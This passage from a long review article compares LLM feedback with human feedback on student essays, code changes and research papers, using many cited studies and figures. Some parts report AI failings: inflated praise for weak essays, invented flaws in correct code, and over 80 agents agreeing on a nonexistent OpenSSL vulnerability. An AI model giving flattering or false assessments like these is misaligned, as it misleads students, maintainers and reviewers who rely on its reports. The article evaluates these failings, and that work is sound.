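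The models were less selective than the instructors, though. The instructors highlighted 43% of an essay on average. Qwen3-Next 80B was close to that at 46% and Llama 3.3 70B highlighted 54%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 highlighted 82% and GPT-5.2 highlighted 88%. Highlighting that much of an essay gives the student little guidance on where to start. The models' comments were also more than twice as long as the instructors', at 87 words against 38, and harder to read. A standard readability formula put the instructors' comments at about an eighth-grade level and the models' at about a college-graduate level, although the students were in high school.

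Each reviewer also ranked the three most urgent comments on each essay, which ought to offset the heavy highlighting, but the rankings may not mean much. Liu and colleagues report that when two reviewers had both ranked comments on overlapping passages, they gave the same rank 38.5% of the time. Later they say that reviewers agreed on urgency "only about a fifth of the time", and none of their tables gives either number. The lower figure may include comments that only one reviewer ranked. Even 38.5% is only slightly better than chance, since two people assigning three ranks at random would agree about a third of the time. These figures also combine pairs of instructors, pairs of models and mixed pairs, so they don't show that the models in particular rank badly.

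Two other college instructors then rated 105 of the comments without knowing who or what had written them. The models' comments scored higher on everything except tone. For comments about particular passages, the largest gaps were in how specific they were (3.80 versus 1.96 on a five-point scale) and how easily a student could act on them (3.61 versus 2.21).

Comment length accounts for much of the difference between the two groups' ratings. Liu and colleagues worked out how each rating rose with word count, then estimated what the two groups would have scored if every comment had been about 64 words long.

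| Quality | Models' lead, as rated | Models' lead at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | 1.85 | 0.45 |
| Easy to act on | 1.40 | 0.42 |
| Accurate in content | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Relevant | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Clear | 0.57 | 0.12 |

The correction probably goes too far. The models' comments were usually longer, so adjusting only for length attributes to length anything else the models did better. A comment that names the exact flaw and explains it also needs more words than "this is unclear". But raters do reward padding, as the NeurIPS trial with lengthened reviews showed, so the models' real lead is probably somewhere between the two columns. This estimate rests on comments about only five essays, and the two raters agreed only moderately. Nobody asked them whether a comment dealt with the essay's main weakness.

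### Choosing which problem to mention

A stricter test allows the model only one comment, so it has to choose. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues asked several models for the single most important point about each paragraph in their college drafts. They used the instructor's comments on the paragraph as a proxy for its real problems and scored how closely each answer matched them, giving partial credit for partial matches. GPT-5.1 reached a precision of 38% and a recall of 27%, and the older Qwen2.5 72B did about as well. None of the 74 combinations of model and instructions scored above 0.4 on F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

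The models' comments matched the instructor's less closely when there was no limit on how many they could make. GPT-5.1's F1 score fell from 0.32 to 0.14 because the additional comments rarely resembled any of the instructor's. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues conclude that LLMs can produce feedback but have difficulty producing the feedback an instructor would put first.

That may well be right, but the scores alone don't establish it, because nobody measured how well a second instructor would have matched the first. In the *FOXGLOVE* data, pairs of comments by two instructors on the same essay overlapped in the sentences they marked 17% of the time, and pairs by an instructor and a model overlapped 18% of the time. If the college instructors differed that much from one another, a score of 0.32 against one of them might be respectable.

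Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, used the same college material to examine what the single comment was about. In one example paragraph, a student lists interests she shares with her twin, including new bands, the musical *Hamilton* and a set of superhero shows. The teacher praised the details, then asked how they together developed one central idea and who the essay was for. Gemini 2 Flash commented that several sentences in a row began with "I love". Llama 3.1 8B suggested more varied sentence structure, and Mistral 7B suggested more details. All three comments are defensible, but the student could follow them all and still have a paragraph without a central idea.

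One example proves little, so the table shows the wider pattern for the instructor and three of the six models. Students in two composition classes taught by the same instructor wrote successive drafts, and the researchers told the models which draft they were reading and what feedback the previous one had received. In the table, "assignment goals" means comments about what the essay was supposed to do, such as the teacher's question about audience, and "mistakes" means comments that identified specific errors.

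| | Goals, first draft | Goals, second draft | Mistakes, first draft | Mistakes, second draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 29% | 17% | 11% | 24% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 10% | 14% | 27% | 12% |
| LearnLM | 17% | 25% | 21% | 7% |
| Mistral 24B | 2% | 10% | 40% | 25% |

The instructor followed the order that writing teachers recommend, with goals first and mistakes later. The three models did the reverse, bringing up mistakes more often in the first draft and goals more often in the second. For Gemini 2 Flash and LearnLM, the rise in comments about goals is small enough to be chance, but the fall in comments about mistakes is not. LearnLM didn't follow the recommended order even though it is a version of Google's Gemini adapted for teaching.

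On second drafts, the models had access to the earlier feedback, much of it about goals and development, and may have continued with the same subjects for that reason rather than through any judgement about the draft. The comparison is also with only one instructor's habits, and all three models are now old. Repeating it with current models would be worthwhile because the order of comments matters more to a student writing several drafts than the total number of each kind.

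Some evidence also comes from fiction. Rashkin and colleagues studied LLM feedback on creative stories in 2025, and Almousa and colleagues cite that study as finding that models have trouble identifying what is wrong with a piece of writing.

### Longer reports and thin essays

Most of the essays in these studies are a few hundred words long. Lo and colleagues studied reports of about 1,500 words, written by 37 undergraduates in Hong Kong on topics in local history. GPT-4 Turbo commented on each report under nine headings from the marking guide: four on content, two on organisation, two on language and one on referencing. The guide therefore determined how the comments divided between surface and substance, but not whether the comments under the substantive headings would be any good.

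The comments were mostly accurate, but often too general to be of much use. Two raters found 86% of the 333 comments accurate, but 59% of the 333 didn't point to anything in the report, although the instructions had asked for examples. Of the accurate comments that did include an example, 69% used it to illustrate only a strength and 22% only a weakness. The wording often came from the marking guide's description of an excellent report. GPT-4 Turbo wrote to one student, in close to the guide's own words, that every body paragraph contained well-integrated evidence, when two of the paragraphs contained no evidence.

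That is a substantive failure, but a count of topics would miss it because the comment is about evidence and sits under the right heading. The errors also depart from the usual complaint because this model was unreliable on surface features too. Of the 46 inaccurate comments, 29 were about referencing, which is close to proofreading. GPT-4 Turbo typically said that the citations were consistently formatted when they weren't, or that the report had a reference list when it didn't.

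The grades that models give are also evidence of which features of an essay affect their judgments. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) had six models score more than 5,000 essays from two collections that people had already graded. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and one each from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 4 families. Compared with the human graders, the models gave higher scores to short or underdeveloped essays and lower scores to longer essays with minor grammar or spelling errors. This pattern is consistent with the models giving more weight to surface errors than to a missing argument.

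The finding could also mean that human graders are too easily impressed by length. A long essay isn't necessarily well developed, and the human grades used for comparison can be wrong. The finding also concerns scores rather than comments, and a model could mark an essay down for its spelling while commenting mainly on its ideas. But the models had to explain their scores, and Mathew and colleagues found that essays tended to score higher when the models praised them more and lower when they criticized them more. A student may therefore get a generous mark for a thin essay, along with comments that barely show how thin it is.

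*Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026), a study of assessment in higher education, reports a similar pattern in other university work. Instructors flagged a conceptual error in 15.0% of their feedback, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini did so in 4.8% to 7.4%. The models' feedback was mostly like a checklist, noting what a student had or hadn't mentioned. It was also less than half as long as the instructors', the opposite of the pattern in *FOXGLOVE*, which left less room to explain misunderstandings. Despite being shorter, the models' feedback to students who scored between 0 and 2 included some praise in 47% to 57% of cases, compared with 22.6% for the instructors. The instructors' tone grew warmer as grades rose, while the models' tone stayed about the same.

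## Do AI code reviewers find faults or matters of style?

### What human reviewers comment on

In the 1970s, code review could mean a formal meeting with a moderator and a checklist, as Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) recount in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*. Now a programmer usually opens a pull request, colleagues comment on the changed lines when they have time, and the programmer revises the code until someone approves it.

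In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird found that developers and managers at Microsoft gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But only about one in seven of the review comments they sampled concerned a defect, and most of those were about minor logic errors. Comments that suggested improvements to working code were about twice as common as comments about defects.

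*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius, 2009) found a similar gap in reviews at companies and in university courses. About three quarters of the problems found concerned maintainability, meaning how easily people can understand and change the code later. The other quarter affected what the program does. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Moritz Beller and colleagues, 2014) found the same three-to-one ratio in two open-source projects. An AI reviewer that made three comments about maintainability for every comment about a bug would therefore match the ratio in these human reviews.

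Maintainability includes much more than polish, as a newer collection with finer categories shows. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,269 pull requests that went through at least two rounds of review. An LLM extracted the defects that human reviewers had raised, and experienced developers checked the results.

| What the human reviewers raised | Share of defects |
|---|---|
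| Names, comments, documentation and layout | 35% |
| Organisation of the code, or the approach it takes | 21% |
| Missing or weak tests | 9% |
| Behaviour (logic, missing checks, speed, security and so on) | 35% |

The first three rows are maintainability and add up to 65%, but only the first is mostly polish. A reviewer who asks for a tangled function to be split up, or for a simpler solution, is asking for a different design, even though users would notice no difference. That is substantive critique, and counting it as "maintainability" along with corrections to misspelled comments will make reviewers look more superficial than they are.

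### A tidy change with two faults

An invented change to a town library's software shows what a reviewer can miss when every line looks fine. The library charges 25 pence a day for late books. The old function returned the fee in pounds, as `0.25 * days`. A programmer wants to store money as whole pence, because computers make small rounding errors with decimals, and writes this:

```python
def late_fee(days_late):
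    """Return the late fee in pence."""
    return 25 * days_late

def format_pence(pence):
    """Write an amount in pence as pounds, so 150 becomes £1.50."""
    return f"£{pence / 100:.2f}"
```

The programmer also updates the screen on which librarians look up fees, and it works. Both functions do what their descriptions promise.

The problems are elsewhere in the program. A module for displaying money already has a function that does the same job as `format_pence`. The script that emails borrowers every night still treats the result of `late_fee` as pounds, so someone who owes £1 for a book four days late is asked for £100.

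| Possible comment | Type | Visible in the changed lines? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name `late_fee` should mention pence. | Style | Yes | Slight |
| `late_fee` accepts a negative number of days. | Function | Yes | Slight, if the program only calls it for late books |
| `format_pence` duplicates an existing function. | Design | No | Moderate |
| The nightly email asks for 100 times the fee. | Function | No | Severe |

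The duplicate does no harm today, but if the library later changes how it displays money, someone may edit one copy and forget the other. The comment about negative numbers concerns function but matters less.

The naming comment is more useful than it looks, because renaming the function would have made the nightly script crash instead of sending out wrong bills. A reviewer could also write "make sure that everything that uses `late_fee` expects pence" without opening another file. That comment is about the right subject, but it leaves the programmer to find the fault.

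### What ChatGPT repeated and what it added

Comments of that last kind were common when Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) compared ChatGPT with human reviewers in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*. They read 739 human comments on 240 pull requests from 40 open-source projects and found 447 that asked for an improvement. They left out pull requests opened by bots, so people probably wrote most of the code. They then had GPT-4 Turbo review each file that had received one of the 447 comments.

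ChatGPT made the same suggestion as the human reviewer in 45 cases, or 10%. The figure rises to 23% if partial matches are included, such as when it raised the same issue but proposed a different solution. ChatGPT did no better on style than on faults. It matched 8% of the requests for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), but none of the seven suggestions to rename a method and none of the comments that corrected the condition in an "if" statement. When the researchers told it to check those names and conditions, it answered "ok" every time.

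The low overlap therefore doesn't support the idea that ChatGPT comments on style and leaves faults to human reviewers. It may not even show that ChatGPT is a poor reviewer, since there was no second human reviewer for comparison.

The 1,189 ChatGPT comments that matched nothing a person had written are more informative. Comments about bugs, robustness and error handling appeared in 70% of the 179 pull requests it reviewed, and comments about formatting, style and names in 18%. By contrast, 266 of the human reviewers' 447 comments asked for some kind of refactoring. Judging by topic alone, ChatGPT's reviews were less superficial than the human ones.

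However, a comment's topic is a poor guide to whether it identifies a fault. Crupi and colleagues read 292 of the extra comments and judged 115, about 40%, to be meaningful. Another 68 were wrong or irrelevant, and the researchers didn't know the projects well enough to judge 23. The remaining 86 were generic. Some only summarised the change, and others amounted to asking "are you sure this is really what you want to do?" A question like that about error handling counts as a comment on bugs even though it doesn't identify one.

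Some of the meaningful comments were very good. In one, ChatGPT caught a mistake that the human reviewers had missed in new code for Certbot, a program that renews websites' security certificates. The code shortened two lists of websites, one for successful renewals and one for failures, but stored the shortened list of failures under the name of the list of successes. This mistake was visible in the changed lines, unlike the fault in the library's emails.

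GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old. It also had only one file at a time to work from, though it matched even fewer human comments when researchers gave it more of the project. Newer systems match more of what human reviewers find. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that tools including Claude Code and Codex found about 40% of the issues drawn from human reviews. In Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 found 56% of the defects that people had raised, and 62% of the defects it reported matched theirs. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 63% and 58%. Both models could read the earlier discussion of each pull request, though, where a colleague may already have named some of the defects.

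### Which bugs current systems find

Other tests use bugs that programmers later confirmed and fixed. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced 174 such bugs in large Python projects to the pull requests that introduced them. GPT-5.2 found 27% of the bugs in a single pass and 33% when the researchers had it look again for anything it had missed. With the second look, the share of comments that another model classed as noise rose from 16% to 34%. The systems found severe bugs most often.

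The study's noise figures are a better guide to false alarms than its very low precision figures (4% and 5% for GPT-5.2), because the precision figures count only the one known bug in each pull request as a correct answer.

The best evidence on recent systems comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the change was merged into the project, and the other half were found after merging. The changes date from 2015 to 2026, so AI may have written some of the newest ones. The AI reviewers could search the whole project and run code, but they weren't told that there was a bug. They had to rank their findings by severity. The table shows the share of bugs that each of four of the models identified in its first five comments.

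| Model | Bugs that human reviewers caught | Bugs that got past human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 64% |

Claude Opus 5 averages 72%, compared with 48% for Opus 4.6, a model only about five months older. The right-hand column is more striking because human reviewers had examined and approved all of those changes, so a system that finds 64% of the bugs in them is doing far more than commenting on style.

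The models also ranked their comments well. Overall, 89% of the bugs that appeared anywhere in a review were in its first three comments. That figure is high partly because most models wrote only two or three comments per change, but Claude Opus 5 wrote about six and still put roughly four fifths of the bugs it found in its first three.

Yang and colleagues then estimated which bugs were easier to find, holding other features of the change constant. The odds of finding a severe bug were 1.9 times those of finding a less severe one. The odds of finding a usability bug were less than half those of finding a bug that affected what the program does. Human reviewers were better than the AI systems at catching bugs that would make the code harder to maintain but worse at catching severe ones, which is nearly the reverse of the usual complaint that AI reviewers notice style and miss serious faults.

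However, to keep the study's test objective, the researchers removed comments about style, naming, tests and refactoring, which would have excluded a problem like the library's duplicate function. Zheng and colleagues' collection does include such problems, and the models tested on it were more likely to miss defects that were complex or inconspicuous. Neither study reports how often an AI reviewer notices that a well-written change has the wrong design.

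Whether a bug was visible in the changed lines alone made an even larger difference than its severity. The odds of finding a visible bug were 2.6 times as high. Yang and colleagues also ran the test on 800 bugs from two large private code collections at one company, where performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the company's bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% of the open-source ones, but that difference explained only about a fifth of the drop. Some of the rest may be because the AI reviewers had already seen the open-source code and its later fixes, which are public.

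Six leading models usually looked at the right file but often missed the bug. They opened the faulty file in 96% of their reviews of the open-source code and commented on it in 80%, but they identified the bug in only 56%. In one case, from the web-testing tool Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition. A code comment and the pull request description both clearly stated what the condition was supposed to do, which made the fault harder to see because the models relied on these statements without checking the condition against them.

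### When the fault isn't there

Yang and colleagues measured recall but not false alarms. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested for false alarms. They gave five models short Python programs, each with a written requirement, and asked whether the program met it. Each program had a correct version and a version with a bug.

The models often rejected correct programs, and asking them to do more mostly made this worse. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no. The figure rose to 59% when it also had to explain its answer, and to 73% when it had to propose a fix as well. Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, did slightly better on the same tasks when it had to explain its answer.

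Very few of the mistaken rejections were about style. Jin and Chen sorted the reasons given in 4,190 of them. The reason was a supposed logic error in 48%, an invented requirement in 14%, an imaginary boundary mistake (such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to") in 13%, and a misread requirement in 12%. Nearly all of these would count as comments on substance if classified by topic.

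Newer models make this mistake much less often, and part of the original problem came from incorrect labels. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models and checked the programs. For the largest of the three sets, the original study's software had loaded the tests without running them, and some of the programs labeled correct were wrong. One was supposed to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. Given 7, it returned 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. The original scoring would have marked a model wrong for correctly rejecting this program.

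| Models and answer key | Correct programs rejected, yes or no only | Correct programs rejected, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 42% | 61% |
| Newer models, original labels | 15% | 20% |
| Newer models, labels checked with stronger tests | 11% | 16% |
| Newer models, disputed programs also checked against the requirement | 4% | 6% |

The last two rows also include some Java programs, and the last may be a little too low because Farrag looked for faults mainly in programs that a model had rejected. The effect was in the same direction but much smaller. The newer models caught about 99% of the buggy programs with either set of instructions. Most of these models were small and cheap. Claude Opus 5.5, which Farrag tested separately, rejected 4% of the correct programs when it had to explain and fix, while the smaller Haiku 5.5 rejected 19% by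 the same answer key.

The order in which the prompt asks for the verdict and the explanation may matter too. Jin and Chen asked for the verdict first, so the explanation could not inform it. In tests on chip designs, Mahmud found that asking for the reasoning first improved the reviews more than any other change.

When most code is correct, even a low rate of false alarms can make a large share of rejections wrong. Farrag estimates that if 10 programs in 100 are buggy, about a third of the rejections that come with an explanation and a fix would be of correct programs. When a model rejected a program that really was buggy, its proposed fix passed the tests 93% of the time, but 29% of its edits to programs that still counted as correct after all the checks failed the tests or didn't run. All of these programs were short and self-contained, so the results provide little evidence about design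 or about faults that lie outside a change.

Measures of precision on real projects are rougher. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares several tools against 1,505 reference comments. Claude Code running Opus 4.8 had 16% precision and 13% recall, and Codex had 28% precision and 5% recall. The paper promotes a rival tool. Opus 4.8 found 47% to 70% of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' test, so these scores probably depend a lot on the choice of answer key.

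False alarms do the most obvious damage in security. Security problems made up only 0.6% of the defects in Zheng and colleagues' collection, so general tests of code review barely cover them. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their rewards for reporting security flaws after AI-generated reports pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. The paper also describes how more than 80 AI agents, including some instructed to argue against the claim, unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single practical test showed that they were wrong. False reports like this one address substance rather than style, but they are less useful than a corrected typo.

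Evidence from everyday use is thinner and harder to interpret. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) covers 3,109 pull requests in which AI agents had written the code. Teams merged 45% of those that only an AI had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. The paper attributes the gap to noisy comments with little to act on. But teams may leave the changes they care least about to the AI reviewer, which would produce the same gap.

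A controlled experiment by Rosalia Tufano and colleagues avoids that problem. Professional developers who started their own review from an AI-written one found more minor issues than developers who worked without one, but no more severe ones, and they saved no time. They also tended to look only at the code that the AI review commented on. A librarian's colleague who began with a list of comments on `late_fee` and `format_pence` would have had little reason to open the script that sends the emails.

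## What do AI referees emphasise in research papers?

Journals and conferences usually ask other researchers to referee submitted papers, judging the work and suggesting improvements. In 2024 Liang and colleagues published an early large test of whether an LLM could do the same, comparing GPT-4's feedback on about 5,000 papers with human reviews. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the overlap as 30% to 39%, comparable to the overlap between human reviewers.

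So GPT-4's comments were related to what referees care about, but overlap doesn't show what subjects the comments covered. Two reviewers who both notice a confusing chart overlap just as much as two who both notice a missing experiment. Later studies that sorted the comments by subject give little support to the idea that AI referees are mainly proofreaders.

### Less about clarity, more about reproducibility

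Li and colleagues had 12 LLMs review 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. They sorted every weakness that human or LLM reviewers identified under novelty, technical quality, significance, clarity, reproducibility or "other".

Nearly all the models devoted less of their criticism to clarity than people did, whereas a referee who mainly proofread would devote more. The gap was 20 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, 19 for Qwen3 235B, 15 for GPT-5.4 and 14 for Gemini 3 Flash. Several models devoted more of their criticism than people did to reproducibility, meaning whether a paper gives enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. The difference was 13 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 11 for Llama 3.3 70B.

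These figures are shares of reviews that differ in length. Human reviews averaged 155 words, while most models wrote two to three times as much and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 516. A review three times as long can give clarity a third of the share that a human review does and still contain as many remarks about it. The labels also overlap. A complaint that a paper never explains how its data were chosen could count as clarity or reproducibility, and the models' instructions named reproducibility as a heading.

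Many of the papers had also been accepted, and OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviews, normally shows accepted papers in their final form. The models may therefore have read versions that the authors had already made clearer.

Even if the gaps are smaller than they look, they point the opposite way from the usual complaint. They aren't entirely favourable to AI referees, though, because Li and colleagues' "clarity" covers organisation, the flow of the argument and the quality of the writing, and writing teachers count the first two among the higher-order concerns. A referee who rarely criticises clarity may be ignoring misplaced commas or failing to notice that an argument is hard to follow.

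Comments on reproducibility can also be more superficial than they sound. Suppose a referee asks for the learning rate, a setting that controls how quickly a model changes during training. The authors can add it to the appendix in one line, so the comment is superficial even though it concerns method. It becomes substantive only if the missing detail hides a fault, such as the authors having tuned their own system carefully but left the systems they compared it with on default settings.

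### Plenty about experiments, little about novelty

In *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave each review comment two labels, one for its target (such as the problem, the method, the experiments or the prior research) and one for the aspect it judged (validity, novelty, clarity or impact). For example, "The baselines are too weak" is about the validity of the experiments, while "A 2019 paper already used this method" is about the novelty of the method.

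Shin and colleagues also used a human standard better suited to judging what matters. They took strengths and weaknesses from ICLR's meta-reviews, in which a senior researcher sums up the individual reviews and explains the decision, so most trivial remarks had probably dropped out already. They chose 676 papers that ICLR had rejected between 2021 and 2024, partly to avoid the problem of revised versions, and had eight LLMs review the same papers.

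Human and AI referees both criticised experiments more than methods, and both focused most on validity. But the AI referees focused on validity much more heavily, while the human referees divided their attention more evenly among validity, novelty and clarity. The AI referees often praised a paper's novelty and rarely questioned it, and they seldom objected to how a paper dealt with earlier research.

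DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the meta-reviews at an F1 of 0.85 on whether to criticise the experiments, but only 0.20 on whether to criticise the choice of problem. The high score is less impressive than it seems, because a model that criticised the experiments in every review would also do well if most meta-reviews did so. The scores also compare only labels, so a model could get credit for criticising the experiments while missing what was wrong with them.

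The models' reviews also varied too little from paper to paper. They seemed to follow a template, with a fairly constant number of points and about as many strengths as weaknesses. Reviews by o1-mini averaged 5.0 strengths and 5.5 weaknesses. The human reviews of these papers contained about two weaknesses for every strength, as one would expect for papers the conference rejected.

AI referees may neglect novelty because judging it requires knowing other papers, whereas a missing control group is often visible in the paper itself. A model with no search tool has to rely on what it learned in training. But people may be wrong to emphasise novelty as much as they do. "Limited novelty" is an easy criticism to make of a paper one dislikes, and Shin and colleagues didn't check whether either group's criticisms were correct.

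The models in this study are all from 2024 or very early 2025, and the newer reviewing systems described below can search the web. Li and colleagues also mention an older finding by Ye and colleagues that LLMs were 4.5 times as likely as people to repeat limitations the authors had already admitted. Such a comment tells the authors nothing new, even if it concerns the paper's most serious weakness.

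### Higher-order weaknesses and deeper questions

Counting topics doesn't show how a reviewer argues, or whether they use a question to request a missing number or to challenge the reasoning. Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) tried to measure both in *Beyond Human-Likeness*. They compared 46,748 human reviews of 11,560 ICLR 2025 papers with one review of each paper by Gemma3-27B, an open model they could run on their university's computers.

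ICLR's review form has separate sections for weaknesses and questions, so the researchers coded them separately, using five frameworks borrowed mostly from education research. The examples here are invented comments on the school-water memo.

| Framework | What it distinguishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson's knowledge types (weaknesses) | Problems of fact or procedure from problems with concepts, contribution or significance | "A lower reading isn't the same as safe water" (concept) |
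| Toulmin's model of argument (weaknesses) | Bare claims from claims with evidence, reasons, context or an answer to objections | "The fall proves little, because unusually high readings tend to drop anyway" (gives a reason) |
| Graesser's question depth (questions) | Requests for details from questions about causes and assumptions | "Why might lead have fallen without a filter?" (deep) |
| SOLO taxonomy (questions) | Questions about one element from questions that connect several | "How does the choice of schools affect the conclusion?" (connects several) |
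| Hattie's feedback functions (questions) | Fixing a detail, explaining the reasoning, or improving the next version | "Could the town retest ten unfiltered schools?" (next version) |

Yang and colleagues call a weakness "high-order" if it concerns concepts, contribution, limitations or significance. In human reviews, 45% of the weaknesses were high-order, compared with 38% in Gemma's. Gemma more often gave an explicit reason for the weaknesses it listed. Its questions were deep about 6 percentage points more often than people's, and connected several parts of the study about 14 points more often. People's questions pointed toward a particular revision about 6 points more often than Gemma's. The differences were much the same for accepted, rejected and withdrawn papers, so revised versions of the accepted papers can't explain them.

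A "high-order" criticism isn't necessarily a severe one. The fatal flaw in the school-water memo, the choice of schools, is a problem of procedure, so this scheme would put it at the lower level, alongside missing implementation details. "The contribution is incremental" would count as high-order even if the reviewer gave no reason. The result fits Shin and colleagues' finding that people say more about a paper's place in its field, but it doesn't show that people find more of the serious faults.

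Gemma also raised more weaknesses per review than human reviewers did, which the shares don't show. Dividing the totals by the number of reviews gives about 13 for Gemma and 7 for a human. Given the shares, that means Gemma raised roughly five high-order weaknesses per paper and a single human reviewer roughly three. Authors at ICLR get about four human reviews, so they would still hear more high-order weaknesses from people. An author reading only Gemma's review would have to pick out the five from the 13.

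In the main analysis, Gemma labelled both its own reviews and the human ones, and its labels were not always reliable. When a person checked 300 points, Gemma's labels agreed with the person's 78% of the time on whether a weakness was high-order, but only 65% of the time on whether it contained proper reasoning. A second model, Qwen3-32B, agreed with the person more often (86% and 89%), and most of the main differences kept their direction when Qwen wrote the reviews or did the labelling. The evidence for the difference in high-order weaknesses is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly how much more often Gemma gave proper reasoning.

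Yang and colleagues then tried to make Gemma review more like an expert. On 600 of the papers, they told it to attend to the importance of the research, its theoretical contribution, alternative explanations, robustness, and whether the claims, methods and evidence fitted together.

| | Human reviewers | Gemma, ordinary instructions | Gemma, expert instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-order weaknesses | 45% | 38% | 41% |
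| Depth of argument (1 to 5) | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| High-order weaknesses that are also well argued | 9% | 12% | 38% |
| Questions that point to a revision | 44% | 36% | 31% |

The instructions changed how Gemma argued far more than what it chose to criticise. The share of high-order weaknesses moved less than halfway to the human level, even though the prompt had nearly listed what to look for. Depth of argument, where Gemma was already ahead, rose sharply, but its questions became even less useful for guiding revision. An editor who saw only the expert version might think the model's judgement had improved greatly, when most of the change was in presentation.

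However, the expert instructions also cut the number of weaknesses listed to about eight per review, which is a substantial benefit to the reader. Gemma3-27B is far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the result may be weak evidence of how those models respond to better instructions.

### What authors and committee members thought

The largest set of opinions on AI reviews comes from AAAI-26, an artificial-intelligence conference that reviewed papers from August to November 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to its human reviews. A purpose-built system with several stages wrote the AI reviews. Authors and members of the reviewing committee could then fill in a questionnaire about individual reviews, which drew 5,834 responses,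 about a third of them on AI reviews.

Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of the nine criteria. The table gives the five largest advantages and all three disadvantages.

| Criterion | Difference between AI and human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | AI better by 0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent hadn't considered | AI better by 0.61 |
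| Suggesting improvements to presentation | AI better by 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | AI better by 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | AI better by 0.48 |
| Overemphasising minor issues | AI worse by 0.38 |
| Containing technical errors | AI worse by 0.22 |
| Making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | AI worse by 0.11 |

This is close to a direct test of the common complaint, and it supports half of it. Respondents thought the AI reviews made too much of small things, but also that they were better at finding technical errors, which was the AI's largest advantage. The two opinions are compatible if the AI reviews mixed serious points with trivial ones and didn't separate them well. Written comments support this reading. In them, respondents complained that the AI had trouble judging which issues were significant, wrote reviews that were too long and misread some equations and tables.

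Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) reports that James Zou, a computer scientist who has run experiments on AI assistance for reviewers, thinks AI is very good at spotting gaps in a paper but that people still need to make the judgement calls.

The survey has some weaknesses that probably favour the AI. Biswas and colleagues helped to build the system they were evaluating. Answering was voluntary, and only 575 responses came from authors rating an AI review, out of nearly 23,000 papers. The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation, so only the human reviews could recommend rejection, and the NeurIPS trial on review quality found that authors tend to mark down reviews that do. Authors supplied about 65% of the ratings of human reviews but 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, so any such bias would lower the human reviews' ratings more. The AI's advantage was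 indeed smaller among committee members.

Among committee members, who had their own reviews to compare with the AI's, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, while 21.3% disagreed. Slightly more, 49.4%, agreed that it had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

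That last figure is low for a system that supposedly catches what people can't. Perhaps many of the extra concerns were real but minor. Committee members may also have already made up their minds, or the AI review may have confirmed a bad opinion they had formed for other reasons. The survey can't distinguish these explanations. Authors split about evenly on whether the AI review had raised important points that the human reviews omitted, with 34.4% agreeing and 37.6% disagreeing.

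### Paid experts against Claude Opus 4.8

Conference reviewers are usually unpaid and short of time, so an AI referee that outperforms them may not have achieved much. King and Worthington wanted a stronger comparison, so they used reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review faculty members' drafts before they go to a journal. Each expert reads the full draft and writes at least one and a half to two pages of constructive advice. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

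The study covers 124 papers and 134 human reviews, written between 2019 and 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest reasoning setting, reviewed each paper twice. In the "matched" version, it had only the paper and the instructions given to the human reviewers. In the "tuned" version, it had a custom prompt and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review. According to 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, the custom prompt told Claude to identify the problems the whole paper depended on, put the two or three most important first, and leave out politeness and padding.

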